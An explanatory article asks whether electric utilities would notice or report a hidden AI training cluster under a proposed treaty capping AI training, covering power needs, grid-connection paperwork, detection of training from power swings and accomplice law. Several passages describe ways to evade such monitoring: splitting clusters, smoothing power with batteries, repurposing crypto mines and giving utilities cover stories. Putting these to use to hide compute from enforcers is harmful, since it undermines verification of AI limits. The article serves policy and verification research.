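# Electric utilities and self-built power plants: who must know about a hidden AI cluster?

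## What is a hidden AI cluster, and why does its electricity supply matter?

A hidden AI cluster is a group of AI chips that is large enough to fall under an agreement limiting AI development but that its operator has not declared to the agreement's enforcers. The idea comes from research on how governments might cap or license the training of the most powerful AI systems and detect anyone who continued in secret. Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data. For the largest models, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months, and the biggest clusters can draw as much electricity as a large city. Anyone drafting such an agreement would want to know whether whoever supplies that electricity would notice an undeclared cluster, and whether they would tell anyone.

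One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations performed by a chip) and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, whatever chips provide it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

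No treaty in force sets such a limit. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats a very large training run as a sign of risk and attaches duties to it, but does not cap its size. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

Their draft lists power monitoring as one of many ways to find chips, alongside supply-chain records, inspections and whistleblowers. In an earlier study from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advised governments to track chips from the factory rather than hope to detect secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and a covert site may be hard to find. Power monitoring is a backup for finding chips that this tracking misses, for instance because someone bought them before the counting began or smuggled them afterwards. Such chips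 can be hidden in an ordinary industrial building. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) call undeclared sites "dark compute" and point out that the equipment for a cluster in such a building can arrive in ordinary shipments and the staff attract no attention. However, the cluster needs a continuous supply of electricity for as long as its chips run.

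### Leniency, and whom it can move

Competition authorities break up secret cartels with a well-tested policy called leniency. The first member to report the cartel escapes punishment or gets a much smaller penalty, and the rest face the full penalty. Each member therefore has to worry that another will report first. In an invented example, keeping the secret is worth 10 to a firm, the penalty is 100, and a firm that confesses first ends up with zero. The firm does better to stay silent only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. If each partner has a 5 percent chance of confessing this year, a firm with one partner faces a 5 percent risk and can stay silent. With ten partners, the risk is about 40 percent, and the firm does better to confess first. Its partners can make the same calculation, which makes them more likely to confess too. A secret among many liable parties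 is therefore unstable even when nobody outside suspects anything.

An AI agreement could use the same device, offering immunity to participants who report a breach. A company training a model in secret needs engineers, a chip seller, a builder and, usually, someone to deliver power. The more of them who could face punishment, the harder the secret is to keep. But immunity is useful only to a party that has done wrong. If the electricity supplier knows about the breach and means to help, it is a knowing participant, and an offer of leniency gives it a reason to report. If it has merely sold power to a paying customer, it is a witness with evidence but no responsibility for the breach, so an enforcer would have to get the evidence some other way, such as through a legal duty to report or a reward.

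One reason to expect an electricity company to be a witness to a hidden AI cluster is that it does not choose its customers the way a conspirator chooses partners. When the AI company xAI asked for power in Memphis, Tennessee, the head of the regional power producer said the producer could not refuse. "We have an obligation to serve," he said, according to Louisville Public Media, though he added that the producer could set conditions and decide when to supply the power.

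### Utility, grid operator, and power behind the meter

The same case shows that "the electricity supplier" may be more than one body. xAI's contract is with Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the local utility. A utility is the company or public body that delivers electricity to customers and bills them for it. The Memphis utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies 153 local power companies in seven states, according to Alabama Public Radio's *TVA keeps heat on in Alabama during winter storm* (2025). The TVA generates electricity and is also the grid operator, so it balances supply and demand across the region's high-voltage network from moment to moment. Elsewhere, one company may do the work of both the local utility and the TVA, or the grid operator may own no power stations.

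Suppose a data center's owner installs gas turbines on its own land and wires them directly to the servers. The utility's meter, at the edge of the property, records only the power that comes in from outside, not what the turbines produce. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation. The site still has a utility connection but makes some or most of its own power. An off-grid site runs entirely on its own generation and has no working link to the public network. It has no utility bill or meter reading, and the utility may never have dealt with its owner.

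Generating power on site is not suspicious in itself. Ostrovsky writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that AI companies have turned to on-site power, typically from natural gas, because they could not get grid connections fast enough. A cheat who wants to avoid the utility might order the same turbines as an honest developer in a hurry.

### How much power a cluster needs

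A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. A common yardstick is a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates its power demand by component. Each chip uses 700 watts, or 70 MW in total. The rest of each server (ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies) adds about 575 watts per chip, for a total of roughly 128 MW. Storage and networking add about another tenth, making about 140 MW, which Patel and Nishball round up to 150 MW.

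The site also needs power for cooling. To estimate a whole site's power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies the power of the computing hardware by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. At peak, the 100,000-chip cluster would therefore need about 180 to 210 MW from its supplier. Patel and Nishball estimate that it would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 181 MW. They price that electricity at $124 million, compared with more than $4 billion for the servers. A cheat who had already paid for the chips could afford to pay two or three times as much for power from a source that wouldn't expose the cluster, which is one reason to take self-generation seriously.

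The table scales the same figures down. It assumes a 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic, at the efficiency Patel and Nishball report for large clusters, and leaves out cooling. The last column uses Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day for an average American household.

| H100 chips | Power for computing hardware | Training done in 100 days | Homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.024 MW | 10²³ FLOP | 20 |
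| 170 | 0.25 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | 210 |
| 6,700 | 10 MW | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8,300 |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 124,000 |

Power companies could not be relied on to police a strict treaty, as the second row shows. About 170 H100s would reach the level that Scher and colleagues want to ban, but they would use no more electricity than a couple of hundred homes, too little for a utility to find suspicious. A violator using 10 MW could do nearly twice the training that Patel and Nishball attribute to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and still look like an ordinary industrial customer. Electricity use is a useful clue to clusters of tens of megawatts or more, but an agreement has to rely on tracking the chips to find smaller ones.

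Whether a load counts as large also depends on the size of the grid. The TVA's demand reached a record 35,319 MW on a freezing morning in January 2025, according to a preliminary figure reported by Alabama Public Radio. A load of 150 MW is about 0.4 percent of that, and even with cooling it stays under 0.6 percent. A regional grid operator could miss it among the daily changes in demand caused by weather. For a local utility, the same load is like adding more than 100,000 homes at a single connection.

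The largest AI sites could hardly go unnoticed. In Epoch AI's November 2026 chart, the largest was the site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of computing hardware. Epoch AI's running database has since listed a larger one, xAI's newer Memphis site, Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, and they describe how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it draws on a given day.

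A cheat could also divide the cluster. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together over long-distance links. Twenty such groups would match the 100,000-chip cluster, and each would need only about 7.5 MW for its hardware. Each site would be easier to overlook, but the cheat would have to avoid detection by up to twenty utilities instead of one, and by twenty sets of landlords and technicians.

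### Why the same computing needs less power each year

These figures will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a computing job that needs P megawatts on today's chips would need P ÷ 1.4ⁿ megawatts on chips made n years from now. A job that takes 150 MW now would take about 77 MW in two years and 28 MW in five. If an agreement relied on suppliers to report customers above a fixed number of megawatts, more computing could go unreported each year unless that threshold were lowered.

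That holds only for a cheat who can get new chips, which chip tracking is meant to prevent. A cheat with old or less efficient hardware would still be conspicuous. Dividing Epoch AI's power estimates by its estimates of computing gives about 84 MW of hardware power per 100,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, about 127 MW for the New Carlisle site, and about 210 MW for *Huawei Horinger*, a data center in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips. For the same computing, a utility supplying a hidden cluster of those Huawei chips would see two and a half times the load of one built like Colossus 2.

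Without an agreement, however, total power demand is rising. Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train frontier models, the most advanced at any given time, has been doubling every year because developers add computing faster than chips improve. A secret project racing against open competitors would have to grow at the same pace, which would make it harder to hide. Under an effective cap, open competitors would stop growing, and the secret project would only need to exceed a fixed level, using equipment that kept improving.

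### Who is hiding from whom

The supplier's value as a source of evidence depends heavily on who the cheat is.

If a company is hiding a cluster from its own government, the utility is a separate organisation with its own regulators to satisfy and little to gain from the secret beyond the customer's monthly payment. The government can demand the utility's records or order it to report every large new connection. If someone at the utility knowingly helped, the government can also credibly offer them leniency, because it would otherwise be the one to punish them.

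A government hiding a cluster from its treaty partners is a much harder case. Scher and Thiergart mainly have this case in mind: they assume that well-resourced states are the ones cheating, and ask how the United States and China could check on each other. Such a government can order the utility to say nothing. It may also own the utility, as China's central government owns State Grid, the country's largest, and the US federal government owns the TVA. Foreign inspectors cannot compel either utility to open its books unless the treaty gives them that power. Private ownership would help only a little, since a secrecy order also binds private companies.

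Leniency also fails because a utility's managers would fear their own government more than the treaty partners. The partners can promise not to penalise a utility that confesses, but they cannot protect its managers from that government. The evidence would have to come from individuals willing to take the risk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, though an engineer who reports a state secret needs much more protection than one who reports an employer.

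Scher and Thiergart say that many of the methods they describe for use between states would also serve a government regulating its own companies. Reports from electricity suppliers are better suited to domestic regulation than to use between states, because they help a government that wants to find the cluster but are of little use against one that is hiding it. An intermediate case is a government that has signed the agreement but would rather not know what its leading AI company is doing. An independent, law-abiding utility might report an unusual new customer as the rules require, but the office that receives the report might file it and do nothing. Treaty partners would learn of the customer only if the report also went to someone outside that government.

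## What does a utility learn about a customer that draws hundreds of megawatts?

A utility learns most of what it knows about such a large customer before it delivers any power. Few places have 150 MW to spare, so a new connection of that size takes engineering studies, construction and a contract, and the customer has to answer questions at each stage.

### From the first request to the meter

A large customer starts by requesting service. TCEC (2026), an electricity cooperative in Texas, asks large customers for their legal name, any parent company, a project name and a short description of their operations. Applicants tick a box for data center, AI, manufacturing, crypto or "other" and certify that their answers are accurate. Large-account staff and network planning engineers are probably the first to see those answers.

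Those engineers then carry out a system impact study. They simulate the grid with the new load attached and look for overloaded lines, unstable voltages and other harm to existing customers. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW, 2025) treats any request for 5 MW or more as a large load. MLGW and the TVA both require a study, and the customer pays. Five megawatts would run the computing hardware for about 3,300 H100s, so engineers at both organisations would examine a cluster far smaller than the largest AI sites.

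The simulation needs a lot of data. ERCOT (2025), the grid operator for most of Texas, gives large customers a 69-question survey. They must supply the site's coordinates, a site plan, a schedule for the growth of the load, the split between computers and cooling, and details of backup power and on-site generation. ERCOT also asks how far and how fast machine learning will make the load swing, and how much computing the customer could move to a data center outside the ERCOT region if the site lost power. Alberta's grid operator, AESO, asks for similar information in its questionnaire, *Data Centre Technical and Operating Characteristics*, including the site's "application" and hourly load profile, which it wants for forecasting demand.

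The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. In its alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026), it urged planners to find out whether a site is for traditional computing, AI training, inference (running a finished model for users) or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages where the uses are mixed. It also wants a new review when an owner repurposes a site, for example from mining to AI training. But NERC will not penalise a company for ignoring the alert. It issued the alert partly because responses to an earlier one showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads.

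A customer could lie on these forms, but a claim to be building a factory would be hard to keep up. The customer would have to submit drawings of motors and furnaces, then explain a building full of servers to visiting engineers. Calling an AI cluster an ordinary cloud data center would be safer, because the electrical drawings would look much the same. The utility might never test that claim. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviewed 160 documents on how computing loads behave on the grid. It found no grid operator whose procedures required it to check a customer's description of the load against the site's measured behaviour, using a standard set in advance.

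After the impact study, engineers carry out a facilities study to work out what to build. MLGW's general counsel, Sink (2024), told the TVA's board that the utility had completed both studies for xAI's first 150 MW and identified the upgrades needed. xAI paid for a new substation that delivers 142 MW, and an existing one delivers the other 8 MW. By this stage many more people know about the customer, including the construction crews at the site, the lawyers who draft the contract, and the senior managers or directors who approve it. xAI's contract also requires it to use less grid power when demand is high, so control-room staff need a way to reach someone at the site.

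The last step is to install the metering and switch on the supply. Under the *LLI Standalone Energization Request* (2025) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, a large load may not start up until ERCOT approves it in writing. The equipment that sends measurements to ERCOT must be working, and the customer must apply again before raising its peak demand. Once the supply is on, control-room staff can watch the load as it changes, and billing staff see how much the customer uses each month.

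### What the meter shows

A billing meter for a large customer typically records the energy used in each interval of about 15 minutes. For a data center, those readings show a high load that barely changes between day and night. That rules out most offices and shops, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large refrigerated buildings among the customers with similarly steady demand.

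Bitcoin mines are the closest match to an AI cluster, because they are also buildings full of computers that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Individual sites reach 500 MW. Cryptocurrency mining is therefore a common and legal explanation for a steady 75 MW load. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load cannot show that a site is used for AI.

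### Power swings from training

Faster measurements also reveal the power swings of a large training run, in which thousands of chips work on the same step at once. The chips compute at high power, exchange results at low power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI server racks, reports that an H100 chip's power draw drops by 80 percent within milliseconds. Because the chips switch together, their swings add up, whereas swings at random times would largely cancel out. The combined swing passes through the building's wiring to the substation and the grid connection, as *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains.

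Few measurements from real sites have been published. Scher and Thiergart quote a report that training Meta's Llama 3.1 model caused instant fluctuations of tens of megawatts across the data center. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a year of high-speed measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, which included an oscillation of about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. The data centers' computing work caused it, though it looked at first like instability in the grid. Dominion also recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz that lasted about two hours. The site's owner traced that one to the units that protect the servers from power cuts, so it was unrelated to what the servers were computing.

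Grid engineers ask about these swings because supply and demand must balance at every moment. According to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, NERC has warned that a large data center's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments at the end of a training phase, then rise again just as suddenly. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, compares the effect of such a drop to the loss of a large generator. Smaller swings that repeat at the wrong frequency can add to the wear on turbine shafts in power stations.

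Engineers also need to know what a site will do when something goes wrong on the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of load in PJM, the grid region that includes northern Virginia, switched to backup power after a single fault on a high-voltage line. This is why engineers ask about a site's backup equipment and the voltages at which it takes over.

Some utilities now limit the swings. Southern Company, which serves several southeastern states, allows a site at most 10 MW of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A 150 MW cluster whose power fell by 30 percent in each cycle would swing by 45 MW, so its owner would have to smooth out most of that with batteries or similar equipment. The *EasyRider* design spreads each drop over 30 seconds or more. Such equipment also removes the clearest sign of training, even when an honest developer installs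 it to protect the grid.

### Can the utility tell training from other loads?

If the power draw isn't smoothed, a suitable meter might detect training quite reliably. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a data center running one dominant job, either training or inference, alongside several smaller ones. Their method looks for the roughly once-a-second training cycle and follows it as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

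At that rate, a site that only served users would set off about three false alarms a day if each five-minute period counted separately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's readings into one test, which had a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. The method still detected 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they tried, which varies the amount of work in each cycle. In small-scale tests, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

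The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A 15-minute billing record is useless for detection because it averages about 900 training cycles into one number. Some utilities own fast enough instruments. The grid monitors that Dominion used typically report 30 or 60 times a second, and NERC wants recorders at computing sites to capture how the sites behave during faults.

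However, the method detects a regular cycle, which is not proof of training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference and the chips' own power controls can produce similar cycles. An engineer who knew only that Dominion's cycle was 0.40 Hz could not say what the computers were doing. That frequency is slower than the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz that the researchers assume for large training runs. But it fits their range for fine-tuning, a smaller job that adapts an existing model, and the 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that they measured from the power controls of a single Nvidia A100 chip.

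The results also depend on how realistic the simulation is. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which mentions grid reports linking AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, likewise relied on a model because measurements from the newest data centers were not public. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal completely.

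Kimpson and colleagues did not test their method on cryptocurrency mines or smelters, but these should be easier to distinguish from training than inference is. Mining machines work independently, so their power draw should not pulse in unison. An aluminium smelter draws power steadily, while the draw of an arc furnace, which melts scrap metal, swings sharply but irregularly. A utility has little need for signal analysis to recognise a smelter, because it has drawings of the plant on file and can see metal leaving the site.

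A cryptocurrency mine is harder to distinguish from an AI cluster that serves users or smooths its power draw. Someone hiding an AI cluster could buy a mining site with a working grid connection, replace the machines with AI chips and stay within the agreed maximum load. The billing record need not change. NERC's proposed review of repurposed sites targets this kind of change for grid-safety reasons, but it works only if the owner reports the change or someone notices it.

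Researchers studying AI agreements have mostly looked for evidence of training inside the data center instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing power sensors near the chips, securing them against tampering, and combining them with checks on what the operator says it ran. Kimpson and colleagues likewise assume that the inspector owns the meter. These methods suit a declared site whose operator may be lying about what it runs there. A hidden site has no inspector's meter, so the enforcer has only the utility's records and whatever the customer told the utility.

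### What keeps the information from travelling

Those records are not freely shared. In the letter to the TVA's board, Sink described the results of xAI's connection studies as "confidential under federal law", but he also named the company and the 150 MW it wanted. MLGW later published the size of each substation's supply, so confidentiality protected the engineering results more than the customer's existence. NERC also protects confidential information in the responses to its alerts, and it passes those responses to the federal energy regulator only in an anonymised report.

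A developer may also ask the utility to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract to keep what it learns private. These agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so they should not stop the utility from answering a legal demand. They would, however, discourage an employee from volunteering information to an enforcer.

Code names and shell companies mainly keep information from the public. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* explains that developers commonly give projects code names and buy land through unfamiliar companies, partly so that landowners don't raise their prices. Project Sail, a nine-building campus planned in Georgia, was at first publicly linked to Atlas Development, not to Prologis, the large property company now developing it. Substations and new power lines still create public documents, but those may not name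 the AI company that will use the power.

The utility usually knows more than the public does, because it has to know whom to bill. But its customer may be only the landlord. A property company can obtain the connection, put up the building and rent it to an AI developer that never deals with the utility.

### Unbilled water in Georgia

One widely reported case seems to show that a utility can overlook a huge customer's connections. Skibell (2026), in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*, described two industrial-scale water connections to a data center campus in Fayette County. The campus belongs to Quality Technology Services (QTS) and had the code name Project Excalibur, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2025, the county's water utility sent QTS a letter charging it $147,474 for more than 29 million gallons. Atlanta Tribune's *Data Center in Fayetteville investigated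 for water usage* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, both connections were installed without the county's knowledge. Skibell, however, reported that only one was unknown to the utility and that the other was missing from QTS's account.

Even that narrower claim is doubtful. Vanessa Tigert, the utility director who sent the letter, told Skibell that staff might have known about the connections, but that the inspection report had not turned up. "I may have hit 'send' too soon," Tigert said. Six days after the article, the county published a correction, *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026). The county blamed the replacement of 33,000 water meters, during which some meters stayed on the old system and were left out of the new billing records. In The Citizen's *Behind Fayette’s QTS Water Controversy*, the county administrator said that staff had inspected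 the disputed meter during construction and believed it was sending readings. The county probably knew about the connections but failed to bill for them for about four months, according to Tigert, or six, according to the administrator.

The same mistake is hard to imagine with hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A builder's crew might connect a pipe to a water main without telling the billing office, but a 150 MW supply needs a high-voltage substation that the power company has to connect and switch on. The missing money would also be much harder to overlook. At the price Patel and Nishball use, a cluster of 100,000 H100s consumes about $10 million of electricity a month. A local utility such as MLGW would have to pay the TVA for all of it without being paid by the customer.

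A power company could fail in the same way, holding evidence of a hidden cluster in an engineer's files without anyone in management recognising it. In the QTS case, staff had inspected the meter, by the administrator's account, yet the director wrote to QTS as though nobody had. The utility had one person for both inspections and plan reviews. It also chose not to fine QTS. "They're our largest customer, and we have to be partners," Tigert said. A power company's managers might also be reluctant to question their biggest customer. The public found out only about a year after the letter, when a resident obtained it through a records request.

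### How much the utility knows

A utility that supplies tens or hundreds of megawatts nearly always knows where the load is and how large. The most likely exceptions are clusters too small to need a study and clusters that share an existing industrial customer's connection.

A utility usually knows when a customer this large is a data center, because the application, drawings and site visits show it. Someone hiding a cluster would have the best chance of avoiding this scrutiny by taking over a mine or factory that already had a large power supply.

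The utility rarely knows what the computers are doing. It relies on what the customer tells it, and the operator can switch from serving users to training a new model without changing the wiring.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the enforcer might not need to know whether a large undeclared AI data center was training anything, because the data center would be a breach either way. The utility could supply the address and the size of the load, but someone would have to compare them with the list of declared sites and then send inspectors to see which chips are inside.

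## Does a utility that supplies a hidden cluster become an accomplice?

A utility that sells power to a hidden cluster on ordinary terms is probably not an accomplice, even if its staff suspect what the customer is doing. In American law, an accomplice generally has to know of the offence and intend to help it. European competition law can hold a firm liable when it knows somewhat less, but the firm must still have intended to contribute. This matters because an offer of leniency will only influence a utility that fears punishment.

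All of this assumes that a country has written the AI agreement into its own law. A treaty binds governments, so a utility cannot be an accomplice to running an undeclared cluster until the country makes that an offence.

### Five states of a supplier

"The utility would know" could mean several things. The table distinguishes five of them for a hidden cluster that draws 150 MW through a new grid connection.

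| State | What the utility knows or has done | Does the breach require it? | Is the utility an accomplice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | It has not noticed the cluster | No, and a new 150 MW connection rules it out | No |
| Aware of the load | It knows the address and the megawatts | Yes | No |
| Aware that it is AI | It also knows that the load is AI chips | No, though staff may well find out | No |
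| Aware of the breach | It also knows that the operator had to declare the cluster and did not | No | Usually not, unless it means to help |
| Agreed to help | It supplies or conceals the cluster in order to make the breach succeed | No | Yes |

The cheat therefore needs the utility to know only about the load. If the cluster is smaller and runs on a factory's existing connection, the utility doesn't need to know even about the load.

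A utility that knows a site is running AI must still compare it with the list of declared clusters to know that it breaches the agreement. A clerk could do this in minutes if the enforcer publishes the list, but the utility cannot check at all if the enforcer keeps it confidential, perhaps to protect the sites from theft or sabotage. If the agreement covered only training, unlike the strict draft by Scher and colleagues, the utility would also need to know what the chips were computing.

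### Must the utility be in on the secret?

One could argue that a utility can't deliver 150 MW to a hidden cluster for years without knowing what the power is for. Its staff study the site, connect a substation and phone the customer when the grid is short of power. Sooner or later one of them would ask what the computers were for, and the cheat would want an ally inside the company to keep the question from spreading. A willing utility could also help in other ways, for example by recording the AI cluster as a cryptocurrency mine.

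But each of those steps can go ahead under an ordinary cover story. Utilities connect legitimate data centers whose owners use code names and nondisclosure agreements, so secrecy alone does not stop a project. Telling the utility the truth would gain the cheat little and would give more people the ability to expose the project. It is safer for the cheat to describe the site as a cloud data center and pay the bill on time.

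The TVA has supplied a secret site before. During the Second World War, the US government secretly built the city of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to make material for the first atomic bomb. It chose the location partly for the power available there, according to the TVA's own history. The site used an enormous amount of electricity, although *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, an article that checked the wartime records, found one officer's figure of a seventh of all US electricity "grossly in error". To plan for such a load, engineers need to know its size, location and timetable, but not what the plant makes. But Oak Ridge was the government's own secret, so it is a better precedent for a state deceiving its treaty partners than for a company deceiving its government.

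A government could forbid power companies to connect any large AI data center that has no registration number. To get a hidden cluster connected, the cheat would then have to deceive the utility with a forged registration or a false description of the site, or find a utility willing to break the rule.

### When does selling an ordinary product become taking part?

American courts have mostly addressed this question in cases about people who sold legal goods to criminals. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged them with joining the distillers' conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime. They cited a rise in sugar sales while the stills were running. One seller had also refused a distiller credit, saying, "I could not trust you, because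 your business is too risky." The Court accepted that some of the sellers may have known what their goods were for, but ruled in the sellers' favour because this did not show that they knew of the distillers' agreement with one another.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939, Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that doctors with drug convictions were buying drugs from it. The company stopped advertising lots of 5,000 tablets, but it kept its bulk discounts and once sent Tate a red sticker suggesting that he stock up.

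The Court gave weight to the kind of goods involved. Unlike sugar, which anyone could buy, morphine had to be ordered by a doctor on an official form, so a huge order was a much clearer warning of a crime. The company had also promoted the sales, and it had a "stake in the venture" because it knew that the profits depended on Tate's illegal trade. The most useful part of the judgment for a utility may be a footnote, in which the Court said that a seller who does nothing to encourage the purchases may have fairly broad immunity, even if the seller keeps supplying the buyer while knowing of the illegal use.

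A utility provides a continuing service rather than goods like sugar or morphine, so a closer comparison is *People v. Lauria*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1967. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he told the police. The court agreed that he knew, but found no proof that he intended to further their business. It said it could have inferred intent from facts such as an inflated price, a service with no lawful use, a volume of sales far above any lawful demand, or illegal customers making up a large share of the seller's business. The prosecution had shown none of these.

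However, prostitution was a misdemeanor, and the court limited its ruling to that less serious class of crime. It thought that an answering service that knowingly took calls for heroin dealers or kidnappers might be guilty on knowledge alone, and it did not settle the rule for other felonies. A utility that knowingly supplied a hidden cluster would therefore be at more risk if the law made running one a serious felony than if it made it a paperwork offence. The court also described a separate crime, misprision of felony, which is concealing a known felony and failing to report it. A utility manager who falsified a customer record to protect the cluster could face that charge without having taken part in the breach.

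More recent Supreme Court decisions favour suppliers. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court rejected a claim by relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack, who had sued social-media companies for letting the Islamic State group use their platforms. The companies allegedly knew about the group's accounts, but they had given it no special treatment, and the relatives could identify no duty to cut it off. In 2025 the Court also rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion, in which Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a merchant is not liable merely for knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods. Failing to act will also rarely make someone an accomplice, unless the law separately requires action.

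In March 2026, the Court applied similar reasoning to Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued for continuing to serve customers who repeatedly pirated music. According to Mann's *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, knowledge was not enough to make Cox liable. Cox would have had to encourage the piracy or offer a service tailored to it. In Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026), Laura Heymann, a law professor at William & Mary, observed that the case against Cox would also apply to the electric company, since piracy needs power too, but added that the opinion leaves its reach over other kinds of service provider unclear.

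### Choosing not to know

A utility that chooses not to ask what its customer is doing is usually safe, but American courts treat some people who avoid learning a fact as though they knew it, a doctrine called willful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a fryer made by the French company SEB, using one bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha later argued that it had not known about the patent.

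The Court ruled against Pentalpha. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, do not meet the test.

A utility whose standard form does not ask about AI registration is not willfully blind in this sense. But suppose an engineer reports that a supposed cloud data center is full of AI chips and is missing from the public list of declared clusters. A manager who then cancels the next site visit and tells staff to stop asking might meet the test. Even then, the doctrine would establish only that the manager knew. If the offence also requires intent to help, a prosecutor would have to prove that separately. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the doctrine already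 went too far, because blindness is not knowledge and judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. A legislature could avoid that dispute by applying its AI law to anyone who "knew or had reason to know".

EU competition law already does something similar. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, organised meetings for two cartels of plastic-additive makers, supplied them with sales data and offered to mediate their disputes. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel. The firm objected that it did not sell the additives and so had no competition to restrict. Advocate General Wahl agreed with the firm in his independent opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to Mondaq's *Advocate General Wahl Issues Opinion on Liability of Cartel Facilitators*. The court disagreed and upheld the fines in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015).

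Under the judges' test, a firm must have intended to contribute to the cartel's common aims. It must also have known what the other members were doing, or have been able to foresee it and been prepared to take the risk. AC-Treuhand easily met the test because its contracts were meant to make the cartels work. The judges contrasted this with "mere peripheral services", which would presumably include supplying electricity to a cartel member's factory.

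Under the judgment, a company can also be liable if it sits through a cartel's meeting without openly objecting or reporting it, because its silence encourages the others and makes discovery less likely. A utility executive who attended a meeting about keeping an AI cluster out of the records could not safely stay silent, though merely reading a monthly bill would not create the same risk.

### Is electricity more like sugar or morphine?

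Electricity for a data center is much closer to Falcone's sugar than to Tate's morphine. Utilities sell it to everyone at published or negotiated rates, and nearly all of its uses are legal. Even a very large order is weak evidence of a crime, because cloud companies, cryptocurrency miners and declared AI developers all have lawful uses for 150 MW, whereas no country medical practice could lawfully have used as much morphine as Tate bought. AC-Treuhand is a poor match because it designed its service around the cartels.

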